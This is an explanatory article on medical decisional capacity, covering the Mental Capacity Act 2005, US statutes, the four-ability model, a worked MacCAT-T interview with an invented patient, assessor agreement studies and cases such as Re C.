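# Decisional capacity: how competent a person must be to have the final say over medical and AI-advised decisions

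## What decisional capacity is and what depends on it

Decisional capacity is the ability to make a particular medical decision for oneself, such as consenting to a treatment, refusing it, or agreeing to take part in a research trial. Doctors and lawyers use the concept to distinguish patients who can make the final decision themselves from those who need someone else to decide for them. Most people never have their capacity questioned, because the law in many Western countries presumes that adults can decide. The question comes up when a patient is confused or very ill, or when she refuses something that everyone around her thinks she needs.

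For medical decisions, "capacity" and "competence" are roughly interchangeable. Some writers use "capacity" for a clinician's finding and "competence" for a court's, but Hawkins and Charland (2008) point out in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Decision-Making Capacity*, that this distinction does not hold in practice and that British and American usage differ.

### What turns on the verdict

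A patient with capacity has final authority over the decision, whether or not others think the choice wise. Hawkins and Charland describe a long-term dialysis patient who cannot have a transplant and would rather die than go on with a life he finds unbearable. If he has capacity, his doctors may think him badly mistaken and argue with him, but they must stop the dialysis.

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* (MCA), which defines capacity in England and Wales, works partly by protecting doctors from liability. A doctor who treats an adult without consent normally risks legal action. Section 5 removes that risk, as though the patient had consented, only if the doctor first takes reasonable steps to find out whether the patient lacks capacity, and reasonably believes both that she lacks it and that the treatment is in her best interests. It does not protect a doctor who knows that the patient has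 capacity and treats her against her will, however good the treatment.

When a patient lacks capacity, the decision passes to someone else, often a surrogate, who is usually a family member. Under the Mental Capacity Act in England and Wales, it may be someone the patient appointed in advance through a lasting power of attorney. If there is no such person, those who treat her must act in her best interests. Other people can then accept a treatment that the patient is refusing, and staff can give it by force, although the Act allows restraint only if it is necessary to prevent harm to her and proportionate to that harm.

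Section 4 of the MCA still obliges the decision-maker to consider her past and present wishes and feelings, anything relevant she wrote while she had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her. He must also encourage her to take part as far as she can and, where practicable, consult the people who care for her. English law used to require much less. In *Re F*, a sterilisation case reported in 1990, the House of Lords held that a doctor served an incapacitated patient's best interests if he followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepted, which is the test for negligence. The Law Commission, the law-reform body for England and Wales, collected the objections to this test in its consultation paper *Mentally Incapacitated Adults and Decision Making* (1991). One critic asked whether anyone would accept, for any other group, that their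 best interests amounted to a right not to suffer negligent decisions.

There are also practical reasons to listen to patients. Hawkins and Charland note that forced treatment may fail if the patient won't cooperate, and that someone with a chronic illness, who will need care again, may lose trust in those providing it. They also report an argument by the philosopher Jaworska that many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease still value things after losing the ability to follow the facts. On her view, carers should, within reason, help these patients pursue what they value now rather than follow a directive written years earlier.

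A doctor who wrongly finds that a patient has decisional capacity leaves her without protection, and one who wrongly finds that she lacks it takes away her power to direct her own life.

### Consent, expertise and autonomy

Capacity is one requirement of informed consent. Many health professionals use a checklist of four: the patient has capacity, the doctor has disclosed the relevant information, the patient has understood it, and her choice is voluntary. If a surgeon hides a serious risk from a patient, or her son threatens her until she signs, her consent is invalid even if she has full capacity. She needs the missing information or protection from her son rather than a surrogate.

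Capacity also does not require expertise. Doctors have a duty to disclose because they know much more than their patients, and most of that gap remains after disclosure. As the Law Commission summarised it, the 1990 Code of Practice to the Mental Health Act 1983 required the patient to understand what medical treatment is, that someone has said he needs it, and why. He also had to understand in broad terms what the treatment involves, its principal benefits and risks, and what will happen if he goes without it. A doctor can tell him all of this. The MCA is more favourable to the patient, because it counts a person as able to understand if he can follow an explanation given in simple language or with visual aids. Neither text requires the patient to check the doctor's reasoning.

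Respect for autonomy is the usual justification for informed consent, but according to Hawkins and Charland, clinicians and lawyers developed the concept of capacity largely without philosophical theories of autonomy. Those theories are too abstract to yield a bedside test, and they typically demand so much that many ordinary decisions would fail. It remains an open question whether a decision made with capacity is also autonomous. A woman who has never examined the values she grew up with might not count as autonomous under a demanding theory, but that alone would be no reason to look for a surrogate.

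### The working assumptions

Nearly everyone who writes about capacity today shares a few assumptions about how to judge it.

Section 1 of the MCA presumes that an adult patient has capacity. Anyone who doubts this must show that she cannot decide, and must first have tried all practicable ways of helping her decide. In court, incapacity must be proved on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not.

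Capacity is judged for one decision at one time. Some decisions are easier to understand than others, and English law has long accepted this outside medicine: a person needs less understanding to marry than to make a complicated will. A patient's capacity can also change with time and place. Medication may leave her drowsy at noon and clear by evening, and someone with moderate dementia may follow an explanation well at home but not on an unfamiliar ward. An assessor who takes the presumption of capacity seriously will therefore look for the best hour and place. Because capacity is specific to the decision and the time, general tests of mental function are no longer accepted as tests of capacity. The mini-mental state examination, for example, has patients say where they are and count back from 100 in sevens. It gives a rough idea of how disoriented someone is, but is little help in judging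 whether she can decide on an operation.

The verdict on capacity is yes or no, although the underlying abilities come in degrees. Two patients of almost equal ability may therefore get opposite verdicts, which can seem crude. Hawkins and Charland defend the yes-or-no verdict on practical grounds, because a patient can't have partial authority over a decision. Either the doctors must honour her choice or someone else will choose, and the people treating her need to know which.

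Finally, a diagnosis alone does not establish that someone lacks capacity. The MCA rules out a finding of incapacity based merely on a person's age, appearance or condition. New Hampshire has a similar rule for mental illness, brain injury and intellectual disability. *The Statutory Codification of Decisional Capacity Standards* (Appel, 2023) compares it with many other state provisions. In England and Wales, however, a person lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain causes her inability to decide, so someone who weighs the facts badly because she is careless or in a hurry keeps her capacity. Other definitions, such as California's, mention only the abilities a person needs, not the cause of an inability.

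### Status, outcome and function

Behind these assumptions lies a choice between different kinds of test, which the Law Commission set out in 1991.

A status test is based on a category a person belongs to, such as her age, her diagnosis or the ward she lives on. It is easy to apply and good enough for some purposes, such as setting a minimum voting age. But the same test can exclude capable people and admit incapable ones. The jury rules of the time barred anyone who regularly saw a doctor for a mental illness, however able, while a severely handicapped person who lived in the community without regular treatment remained eligible.

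In an outcome test, the assessor judges a person's competence by what the person chooses. If the choice conflicts with the assessor's values or with conventional wisdom, the assessor concludes that the person could not have made it competently.

A functional test of capacity is based on how the person decides, specifically whether she understands the general nature and likely consequences of the decision and can communicate it. English law already leaned towards this test in 1991, at least in theory, but the Law Commission suspected that in everyday practice people often judged capacity by status and outcome.

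There was American evidence for that suspicion. Roth, Meisel and Lidz (1977), in *Tests of Competency to Consent to Treatment*, described five tests then in use:

- whether the patient shows any choice at all
- whether the choice has a "reasonable" outcome
- whether it rests on "rational" reasons
- whether the patient is able to understand
- whether she has actually understood

They found that doctors stressed some tests and played down others depending on the circumstances of the case. The Law Commission drew on this finding and on Australian work to describe a "treatment bias". Doctors are inclined to treat, so they apply an easy test to patients who accept a promising treatment and a hard one to patients who refuse it.

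The main argument against judging capacity by outcome is that a patient who keeps her authority only while she agrees with the doctor has none, because authority matters precisely when the two disagree. Under the MCA, therefore, nobody may treat a person as unable to decide merely because she makes an unwise decision. The official *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* state that a person with the necessary ability has the right to make "irrational or eccentric decisions". The Australian Law Reform Commission also adopted the principle that assessors should consider a person's ability to decide rather than the outcome of the decision.

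The word "merely" in the English rule matters because a very strange decision can be a good reason to look more closely at a person's capacity. The President's Commission, a United States government body on medical ethics, had already said in 1982 that disagreement with a patient should prompt an evaluation of her capacity but should not decide the result. To find that she lacks capacity, the assessor has to identify a fault in how she reached the decision.

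Assessors may be unable to keep their own values out of the assessment. The Law Commission saw that a doctor who examines a patient's reasoning might call it irrational simply because he cannot accept that anyone would run such a risk, or care so much about such a thing. He would then, in effect, be applying the outcome test. Some philosophers, including Culver and Gert, would let the harmfulness of a choice count openly. Clinicians have mostly disagreed and regard the functional test as settled.

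### How the current standard came about

Until the 1970s American medicine was highly paternalistic. Appel dates the change to the rise of patient autonomy and to *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the leading case on informed consent. Once patients had a recognised right to decide, doctors needed a way to tell who was able to make decisions.

Roth, Meisel and Lidz did not think a single test of capacity would ever suffice, and compared the search for one to the search for the Holy Grail. The President's Commission instead named components of capacity: a reasonably stable set of values and goals, the ability to understand and communicate information, and the ability to reason about one's choices. Appelbaum and Grisso published the lasting version in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1988. On their account a patient must be able to understand the relevant information, appreciate what it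 means for her, reason with it and express a choice.

Their model spread fast, and Appel suggests this was partly because few states had a legal definition of clinical capacity in the late 1980s, so doctors could adopt a new method without anyone's permission. By his count, 41 states and the District of Columbia now define capacity by statute, and 33 of those 42 definitions include at least two of the model's four abilities. Doctors who want to replace the model with one that gives more weight to a patient's long-held values would need new legislation in 32 jurisdictions.

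### Who makes the assessment

In practice, a clinician usually decides whether a patient has capacity, often the one treating the patient. Appel found that 39 American jurisdictions specify by statute who may make this decision. Nearly all of them choose clinicians, and 29 require only one. Only three also let a court decide directly. Under California's code, a court is normally the wrong place for health care decisions unless there is a controversy, and other jurisdictions seem to share this preference. In England and Wales, the person carrying out the care or treatment must assess capacity, and that person may be a nurse or care worker as well as a doctor.

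Courts get involved when someone disputes the finding or what would be best for a patient who lacks capacity. The MCA set up the specialist Court of Protection to deal with such cases. Until someone challenges it, the clinician's assessment typically has legal force.

Letting clinicians judge capacity keeps most patients out of litigation, which would be slow, expensive and, for everyday treatment, absurd. But it also leaves the judgment to the people whose advice the patient may be refusing. The Law Commission worried in 1991 that a doctor might be tempted to find a patient incapable, and that the issue might never come up unless the patient actively objected. A more recent study by Garrett and colleagues, cited by Appel, found that medical teams requested capacity assessments for Black and Hispanic patients more often than their share of hospital inpatients would predict. A significant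 portion of those consultations were irrelevant to the patients' care. These findings concern requests, so they do not by themselves show that the verdicts were wrong. However, the verdicts get little outside scrutiny. Commentators once predicted that patients would sue over negligent assessments, but Appel found that few if any have.

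## The four abilities and the interview that tests them

Clinicians judging capacity usually look for Appelbaum and Grisso's four abilities: understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice. An invented patient, Mr Doyle, can illustrate them. He is a 79-year-old widower with early dementia, and doctors have found a tumour in his bowel. His surgeon recommends an operation with a good chance of curing him. The alternative is a stent, a mesh tube that would hold the bowel open for a time while the cancer kept growing. Mr Doyle says he would rather not have the operation, and the surgeon wonders whether he is able to decide.

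### What each ability requires

Understanding is the ability to grasp the relevant facts about the condition, the treatment options, and their benefits and risks. The assessor explains these and then asks something like "Can you tell me in your own words what the doctors found and what they want to do?" Mr Doyle fails if, after a second explanation, he still answers, "They want to take my appendix out." It is harder to decide how much understanding to require. Hawkins and Charland, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describe a minimal reading that requires only bare comprehension of the facts. Most writers think this is too little for a medical decision, but a very demanding reading would disqualify too many people.

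Appreciation means recognising that the information applies to one's own situation. The assessor might ask, "Do you think this is what is wrong with you?" Mr Doyle fails if he says, "A growth like that can kill a man, but there's nothing growing in me," because he has the facts right but does not connect them with himself. People disagree about which kinds of disbelief should count against a patient.

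Reasoning is the ability to compare the options and their consequences and reach a choice that follows from the comparison. A typical question is "What makes the stent better for you than the operation?" If Mr Doyle has just said that the operation would give him the most time, and then answers, "I want whichever gives me longest, so I'll have the stent," he fails, because his choice contradicts his own reason for it. A patient can pass with an unusual reason. If Mr Doyle chooses the stent because he would rather die at home with his dog than risk a month on a ward, the surgeon may think this a bad choice, but it follows from his reason.

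Expressing a choice is the ability to communicate a clear and reasonably stable decision. Mr Doyle fails if, when asked which option he has decided on, he agrees to the operation, withdraws and agrees again within ten minutes, for no reason he can give. Some stroke patients fail because they cannot speak or even blink to signal what they want, though their minds may be active. Appelbaum and Grisso thought it "clearly wrong" to conclude that patients lack this ability when they could answer but choose not to, yet Appel reports that many practitioners now use their model to reach that conclusion.

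### The interview, step by step

The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T) is a 15- to 20-minute interview that covers all four abilities. *The MacCAT-T* (Grisso, Appelbaum and Hill-Fotouhi, 1997) reports a trial of the interview with 40 people recently hospitalized with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder and 40 matched people without mental illness. As a group, the patients did worse on understanding and reasoning, but many did as well as the comparison group.

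The interview is semi-structured. Its topics are fixed, but the assessor supplies the medical content for each patient and can ask follow-up questions. So before she meets Mr Doyle, the assessor reads his notes, talks to the surgeon and picks the eight facts he needs to understand about his illness, the operation, and its benefits and risks.

She begins with the illness, telling him that he has a tumour in his bowel, that it is cancer, and that it will probably block the bowel if nobody treats it. Then she asks him to explain this in his own words, because a patient can repeat a phrase without knowing what it means. "There's a growth down there," he says, "and it's a bad one." He hasn't mentioned the blockage, so she asks what might happen without treatment. He can't remember. She explains again, and this time he says, "It bungs me up."

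She goes through the operation in the same way. Mr Doyle knows the surgeon would "cut that bit out and sew me up", but he is vague about the week in hospital. On the benefits and risks, he says the operation might cure him and he might "come home with a bag". The gravest risk is a potentially fatal leak where the surgeon joins the two ends of the bowel. After a second explanation he says, "It might come undone inside."

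The assessor rates each answer 2 for adequate, 1 for partial or 0 for inadequate. For understanding, she averages the ratings within each of the three topics and adds the averages, which gives a score from 0 to 6. Appreciation runs from 0 to 4 and has two ratings, one for whether the patient accepts that he has the illness and one for whether he sees that the treatment might help him. Mr Doyle gets full marks on both. "That's what I've got, they showed me the picture," he says, and he agrees that the operation might get rid of it.

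She then describes the stent and asks which option he prefers and why. Reasoning has four ratings and runs from 0 to 8. As *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease* lists them, the assessor looks at whether the patient:

- identifies consequences of the treatment
- compares the alternatives
- anticipates effects on his everyday life
- makes a final choice that follows from his own explanation

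Mr Doyle says his wife Jean had an operation and never came home. He says the stent would get him home by the weekend, while the operation would keep him in hospital for a week and he might come out worse. He couldn't walk the dog with a bag on. But he also says he wants to see his granddaughter married next summer, and the surgeon has told him the operation gives him the best chance of living that long.

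Finally the assessor asks for his decision, which she rates from 0 to 2. "No operation," he says. "Just the tube."

Two careful raters could hear this interview and score it as follows.

| Subscale | Range | Stricter rater | More generous rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0–6 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Appreciation | 0–4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reasoning | 0–8 | 6 | 8 |
| Expressing a choice | 0–2 | 2 | 2 |

On understanding, the raters differ over two answers. The stricter rater gives "It bungs me up" and "It might come undone inside" 1 each, because Mr Doyle didn't say that either event is dangerous. The other rater gives each answer 2, because Mr Doyle has the right idea in plain words. On reasoning, they differ over the wedding. The stricter rater thinks his choice defeats his own aim and gives 0 for consistency. The other rater thinks he has two conflicting aims and has chosen between them, and gives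 2.

A good assessor would ask him how the stent fits with wanting to be at the wedding. If he answers, "I'd sooner miss it than end up like Jean," most of the apparent contradiction disappears. If he looks puzzled and says that of course he'll be there, the stricter rater has a point. The interview format allows this question, but the assessor has to think to ask it.

Mr Doyle's poor memory also affects his score. Karneboge, von Boehn and Haberstroh (2025), in *Standardization of criteria in MacCAT‐T and MacCAT‐CR for monoclonal anti–beta‐amyloid antibodies*, warn that the MacCAT-T depends heavily on verbal recall, which may put people with dementia at a disadvantage. The version for research consent, the MacCAT-CR, comes with cards that show the patient the main points. A similar card might have let Mr Doyle answer the question about the blockage the first time.

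### Choosing what a patient must understand

The understanding score also depends on which facts the assessor selected beforehand. The manual tells her to concentrate on the two or three most important points about the treatment's features, benefits and risks, but leaves the selection to her, so two assessors could test the same patient on different facts.

Karneboge and colleagues tried to standardise that selection for lecanemab and donanemab, two antibody drugs for early Alzheimer's disease. The drugs slow decline modestly and can cause swelling or small bleeds in the brain, called amyloid-related imaging abnormalities (ARIA). The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts vote, see how the group voted, and vote again. Twenty-five clinicians from five European countries voted in the first round and 21 of them in the second. For each drug, they chose three features, along with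 two benefits and two risks, from lists drawn largely from the prescribing information.

For lecanemab, they agreed that a patient should understand that she will have an infusion in the clinic every two weeks and three to five brain scans in the first year. She should also know how much the drug slowed cognitive and functional decline compared with placebo. The two risks she should understand are symptomatic ARIA, which affects 3% of patients, and infusion reactions such as fever and nausea.

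Severe bleeding in the brain did not make the list for either drug. It affected 0.7% of patients on lecanemab and 0.1% on placebo. Twelve per cent of the experts chose it in the first round and none in the second. No expert in either round chose donanemab's increased risk of death, listed as 0.1% against zero. A patient could therefore get full marks for understanding without being asked about the most serious risks.

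Karneboge and colleagues stress that the doctor must still disclose everything relevant, and that the chosen items only check whether the patient has understood the main points. The experts could also choose only two risks, so they had to leave some out. Even so, their choices show a preference for common harms over rare and grave ones. An assessor with the same preference might ask Mr Doyle about wound infections but not about the fatal leak.

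The second-round agreement of 81% to 100% on each chosen item is weaker evidence of consensus than it looks, because the experts had seen the first-round results, and voting again with those in view pushes people towards the leading answers. Support for including symptomatic ARIA with lecanemab rose from 20% to 81%, although part of that rise probably occurred because three overlapping statements about ARIA had split the vote in the first round. Several experts also disliked how the list expressed the benefits. A patient who can recite a "28% reduction" in decline may not know how much difference the drug would make to her, and one expert wanted patients to be told what the figure means in absolute terms and that its clinical relevance is unclear.

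### Why there is no pass mark

The MacCAT-T manual provides neither a total score nor a cut-off, although other researchers have proposed cut-offs, as *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* notes. There are good reasons for leaving both out, even though the tool produces many numbers.

A total score can hide a serious weakness in one ability. If Mr Doyle answered everything else perfectly but insisted that the scan belonged to another man and that surgery could do nothing for him, he would score 0 for appreciation but still get 16 of the 20 points available across the four subscales. Bilanakis, Vratsista and colleagues (2013), in *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment*, avoided analysing total scores because one low subscale score may be enough to suggest incapacity.

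A cut-off for each subscale would avoid that problem, but someone would still have to set it, and the right level depends on the decision the patient faces. Scoring four points for understanding a bowel operation is a different achievement from scoring four for understanding a flu vaccination. Grisso and Appelbaum also wanted assessors to consider what the choice demands of the patient and its possible consequences.

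The choice of cut-off can change the verdict for many people. *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent* compared two ways of setting cut-offs for a decision about joining research. 31 people with Alzheimer's disease (84%) fell short on at least one ability when the thresholds were based on normal scores, but only 23 of the same patients (62%) did when they were based on expert judgement.

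The MacCAT-T gives the clinician organised evidence, but she still has to decide whether it is enough. *The Effects of Brain Tumours upon Medical Decision-Making Capacity* describes structured tools as substantially more robust than a clinician's appraisal alone, but says they all rely on her subjective reading of what the patient says.

### The abilities in law

Lawmakers have adopted different parts of the four-ability model, so a patient with one weak ability may have capacity in one place and lack it in another.

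Under the MCA, people in England and Wales lack capacity to make a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain prevents them from doing any one of four things: understanding the relevant information, retaining it, using or weighing it, or communicating their decision. The American model does not list retention separately. The Act states that a person who can retain the information only for a short period may still be able to decide, so Mr Doyle is not disqualified even though he will probably have forgotten the details by teatime. The English list omits appreciation, so assessors generally have to consider it under "use or weigh".

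Ontario's Health Care Consent Act of 1996 requires that a person be able to understand the information relevant to the decision and appreciate the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding or not deciding. It does not list reasoning as a separate ability. In Toronto, Mr Doyle's remark about the wedding would therefore matter mainly if it suggested that he could not foresee dying sooner without the operation. An assessor in London could also ask whether he had weighed the wedding against dying sooner.

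American statutes vary even more. Of the 42 jurisdictions in Appel's 2023 survey that defined capacity, 10 included three or four of the abilities, 23 included two, six included one and three included none. Communicating a choice was the most common ability, included by 30. Few mention reasoning, and Appel names South Carolina and Utah as the states that explicitly require it, although the statutes he reproduces for Maryland and Indiana have similar wording. Maryland requires the patient to be able to make "a rational evaluation of the burdens, risks, and benefits". Arkansas requires only that the patient be able to understand the benefits, risks and alternatives and make and communicate a decision, so Mr Doyle's doubtful consistency would matter less there.

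These counts are approximate because they depend on how one reads the statutes. Connecticut and Illinois both refer to understanding and appreciating the nature and consequences of a decision, and to reaching and communicating an informed decision, but Appel puts Connecticut in the top group and Illinois among the states whose statutes include two abilities. Even so, most American legislatures wrote only part of the model into law and left clinicians to supply the rest.

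Attempts to make state laws uniform have had limited success. In 1993 the national commission that drafts model state laws proposed a Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act, with the definition that Arkansas now uses. By Appel's count only seven states had adopted the act, though others borrowed from it. The commission produced a new version in 2023, the year of his survey, so his grouping may be out of date for states that adopt the new version.

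### How far assessors agree

If capacity depends on so much judgement, two competent assessors might reach opposite verdicts on the same patient. Researchers usually measure their agreement with kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Without this correction for chance, raw percentages overstate agreement between assessors who nearly always give the same verdict. If two doctors each declared a random 80% of the same patients capable, they would agree 68% of the time.

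The best-known evidence on how physicians judge capacity without a scoring system comes from *Consistency of physician judgments of capacity to consent in mild Alzheimer's disease* (Marson and colleagues, 1997). Five physicians with experience of assessing dementia patients watched videotapes of standardised interviews with 16 healthy older people and 29 people with mild Alzheimer's disease. They disagreed significantly over the patients with Alzheimer's. Since they had all watched the same interviews, they must have drawn different conclusions from the same answers.

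Telling assessors what they are judging helps them agree. In a follow-up study, *Consistency of physicians' legal standard and personal judgments of competency*, Marson and colleagues (2000) had physicians apply specific legal standards. Experienced doctors then agreed in more than three quarters of the Alzheimer's cases, according to *Understanding competency standards*, a summary from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where Marson worked. That is a raw percentage, which includes agreement by chance, so the improvement may be smaller than it sounds.

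Trained raters agree very closely when scoring the MacCAT-T. In the original 1997 study, three raters scored 20 patients and 20 community members. Their intraclass correlations, another measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, were 0.87 for appreciation and 0.91 or higher for the other abilities, according to the summary sheet *BioPsychoSocial Assessment Tools for the Elderly*. Bilanakis and colleagues got figures of 0.96 or more with three psychiatrists and 39 Greek inpatients. But in that study one psychiatrist interviewed each patient and the other two scored the recording. In ordinary practice, a second assessor would hold her own interview, ask different follow-up questions and perhaps see the patient on a better day.

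Cairns, Maddock and colleagues (2005) ran this harder test in *Reliability of mental capacity assessments in psychiatric in-patients*. Two researchers separately interviewed 55 patients at a London psychiatric hospital, one to seven days apart, using the MacCAT-T and a clinical interview. They gave the same yes-or-no verdict in 91% of cases. Each found that a little under half the patients lacked capacity, so they would have agreed in about 51% of cases by chance. The formula gives (0.91 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.82, which is very high for a judgement of this kind.

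The interviewers agreed less on the separate abilities than on the overall verdict, with kappas of 0.71 for appreciation, 0.65 for understanding of the main treatment, 0.54 for reasoning and 0.33 for expressing a choice.

Cairns and colleagues also gave the interview transcripts to four senior clinicians. When the clinicians rated the first interviewer's transcripts alone, the mean kappa was 0.60, and one pair's kappa was only 0.32. For the second interviewer's transcripts, they also received a summary of about 200 words on each patient's history, and the mean rose to 0.84. The researchers attribute the rise to the extra information, but practice may also have helped, since the clinicians rated the second batch after the first.

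When the raters met to discuss their disagreements, they found that most concerned reasoning and appreciation. Some raters were satisfied if the patient reasoned well at some point in the interview and that reasoning broadly fitted the final decision. Others treated anything beyond a trivial inconsistency as proof of incapacity. The two raters in Mr Doyle's case differ in the same way, and more training in the scoring rules would not settle their disagreement, because the rules do not specify how much inconsistency is too much. This matters especially in general hospitals, because Owen and colleagues (2013) found that, among patients with good understanding, reasoning counted for more in verdicts on medical patients and appreciation for more in verdicts on psychiatric patients.

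The group also thought it had probably been readier to find capacity in patients who accepted treatment. The same habit appears in *Conceptions of decision-making capacity in psychiatry*, an interview study of Swedish psychiatrists. Besides the familiar abilities, they considered whether the patient had made a medically sound decision, which is a form of the outcome test.

Two people using the same instrument can agree closely and still be measuring the wrong thing. Gurrera, Karel and colleagues gave three capacity instruments to 79 people with mild to moderate dementia. The instruments agreed fairly well on understanding (0.618), only moderately on overall capacity (0.451), and no better than chance on reasoning and appreciation. This may be partly because their designers define the abilities differently. *Assessment of decisional capacity*, a review of such instruments, found that some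 test appreciation by whether the patient acknowledges his illness and the possible treatments. Others test whether he can foresee the consequences of his decision, so Mr Doyle could pass the first kind of test and fail the second.

Clinicians never use any of these instruments with most patients. Karneboge and colleagues cite a recent survey in which only 4% of psychiatrists used the MacCAT-T in clinical practice. Adapting it to each case takes effort, and staff on busy wards have little time. Cairns and colleagues also asked a member of each patient's clinical team, usually a nurse, to judge whether the patient had capacity. The agreement of 0.51 between the teams and the researchers is probably a better guide to ordinary practice than the 0.82 between two researchers with the same training and tool.

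### Who gets assessed

In agreement studies, researchers choose which patients to interview. On a ward, someone has to doubt a patient's capacity before an interview takes place, and staff doubt the capacity of some patients more often than others.

Karneboge and colleagues report that families and clinicians often question the capacity of people with early Alzheimer's disease because of the diagnosis alone. They also report that people tend to assume patients with mild cognitive impairment have capacity because the word "mild" is reassuring, although some of these patients lack it. Mr Doyle's dementia is on his chart, so a refusal from him will probably attract more attention than the same refusal from a man whose memory nobody has tested.

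The setting also matters. *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients* classified 1,732 assessments by the decision at issue. Admission to the hospital accounted for 43% and psychiatric treatment for 25%. Only 10% concerned physical health care, such as Mr Doyle's operation, though the mix would presumably be different in a general hospital.

Race appears to matter too. The main evidence is that Garrett and colleagues found a disproportionate number of requests for Black and Hispanic patients. They compared referred patients with all inpatients. A fairer comparison would be with inpatients who had similar illnesses and faced similar decisions, since some of the gap could reflect differences in who was confused or seriously ill. But those differences do not easily explain the many requests that proved irrelevant to treatment. If a difficult decision had raised a team's doubts,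 we would expect the answer to matter to the patient's care.

An unnecessary referral can do harm even when the assessor finds that the patient has capacity. Appel cites commentators who want clinicians to think of the assessment as an intervention with its own risks. The patient learns that her doctors doubt her ability to decide, often when a psychiatrist she did not ask to see arrives. That can distress her and damage her trust in the people treating her, and Appel thinks the damage may be worst in communities with good historical reasons to distrust doctors.

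## Appreciation: when a patient does not believe the advice

Mr Doyle got full marks for appreciation because he agreed that he had a tumour and that the operation might get rid of it. Other patients understand everything the doctor tells them but think it is wrong. Some of them are deluded. Others belong to a faith that teaches something different, have distrusted hospitals all their lives, or hope for more than the doctors think possible. The assessor has to work out whether such a patient is unable to decide or disagrees with the doctors.

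### Believing the facts and imagining the outcomes

On the weak reading of appreciation, a patient appreciates the medical facts about her illness and its treatment if she believes that they apply to her. *Clinicians' Guidelines for Assessing and Presenting Subtle Forms of Patient Incompetence* describes a 50-year-old man with psychotic depression whose doctors proposed electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), in which a current passed through the brain causes a brief seizure. He could repeat that ECT succeeds in 90% of cases and list its side effects, but he was certain that he would be among the 10% it fails and that he would suffer the side effects. Because of his depression, he did not believe that the figures applied to him.

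The strong reading also requires imagination. The philosophers Buchanan and Brock, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, want a patient to grasp what it would "feel" like to be in each possible future and to use this in deciding. A man choosing between dialysis and death would have to picture the weekly routine of the clinic, the diet and the tiredness. Someone who has never pictured these things seems not to understand what he is choosing. However, an assessor cannot easily tell whether a patient has pictured them well. Most people also predict their own future feelings badly, so a test that required this would disqualify many ordinary adults. Many writers therefore use only the weak reading, as the MacCAT-T does.

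A lucid person can lose the final say even under the weak reading, so it matters a good deal which kinds of disbelief count as a failure of appreciation.

### When disbelief counts as a failure

Grisso and Appelbaum never meant every disbelieving patient to fail. In a definition quoted in *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research*, they apply the idea to people who fail to accept the relevance of their disorder or treatment "because of cognitive deficits or emotional states". Their 1998 book on assessing competence sets three conditions, and a patient fails on appreciation only if her belief meets all of them:

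- It is substantially irrational, meaning a serious distortion of reality and not just a minority opinion.
- It results from impaired thinking or feeling.
- It bears on the treatment decision.

The third condition is the easiest to apply. A man who believes he is the rightful king of Portugal can still refuse a hernia operation if his reason is that he dislikes anaesthetics. The other two conditions are harder to apply, as the cases of four patients show.

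Hawkins and Charland describe an elderly woman with dementia whose feet are gangrenous. She can repeat what the surgeons have told her, that they want to amputate because she may die otherwise, but she also talks about what she will do once her feet have healed. The example closely resembles the case of Mary Northern, a 72-year-old Tennessee woman who lived alone and developed gangrene in both feet, probably from frostbite and then burns. The court that heard her case in 1978 found that she wanted both to live and to keep her feet, and would not accept that she might have to choose. In Hawkins and Charland's example, the woman's belief that her feet will heal meets all three conditions. The tissue is visibly dead, her dementia explains why she does not see this, and her refusal depends on the belief. If she had said that she would rather die than lose her feet, her doctors would not have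 had this ground for overruling her.

A Christian Scientist may believe that only prayer can heal her, whatever her doctor says. A doctor without religion might think this as irrational as the belief that dead feet will recover, so the matter is settled by the second condition rather than the first: she learned the belief from her church, and her mind works normally. A religious belief can also be a symptom. If a woman with no previous interest in religion announces in the third week of a manic episode that God has cured her kidneys, the assessor should ask when the belief began and whether anyone who shares her faith recognises it.

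A patient in protective denial is a harder case. Appel describes a cancer patient who objects to chemotherapy because he is denying his diagnosis to avoid being overwhelmed by it. Appel thinks he is hard to distinguish from a patient who objects because of cognitive impairment. The denial distorts reality and bears on the decision, so whether he lacks appreciation depends on whether his fear counts as impaired feeling. Grisso and Appelbaum's phrase "emotional states" is broad enough to include fear. Yet terror is a normal response to a cancer diagnosis, and denial may help a person cope for a few days. The doctor should ask again in a week if treatment can wait that long, but if it can't, the three conditions are little help.

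Appel's other example is a man with a life-threatening illness who doubts that conventional medicine ever works. He has doubted it for most of his life because of a false but deeply held view of science. Appel objects that the four-ability model does not distinguish him from a patient whose doubts come from a psychotic delusion, and that assessors using it would probably reach the same verdict on both. This objection is fair when an assessor records only whether the patient believes her. It is weaker against the three conditions, because the second condition distinguishes the two patients by the cause of their disbelief.

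The cause of the disbelief matters, even though both men could die of the same mistake, partly because treatment may lift the delusion, and the deluded man might then be appalled at what he refused. The distrustful man has no delusion to recover from, and overriding him means overriding the person he has been for decades. Distrust also may not be irrational. A patient who doubts her surgeon because of how a hospital treated her mother is drawing on evidence, even if she reaches the wrong conclusion.

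### Re C and Starson

The leading English case, *Re C*, reported in 1994, also involved a gangrenous foot. C was a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia at Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital. A surgeon put his chance of survival at 15% unless his leg was amputated below the knee, but C refused the operation. More conservative treatment averted the immediate danger. The hospital would not promise not to amputate in future, so he asked the High Court for an order forbidding amputation without his written consent.

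C had grandiose delusions, including that he had had an international career in medicine, and he was confident that he would survive with the help of God and good doctors and nurses. Mr Justice Thorpe asked whether C could take in and retain the information about the treatment, believe it, and weigh it to reach a choice. He found that C could do all three, and granted the order.

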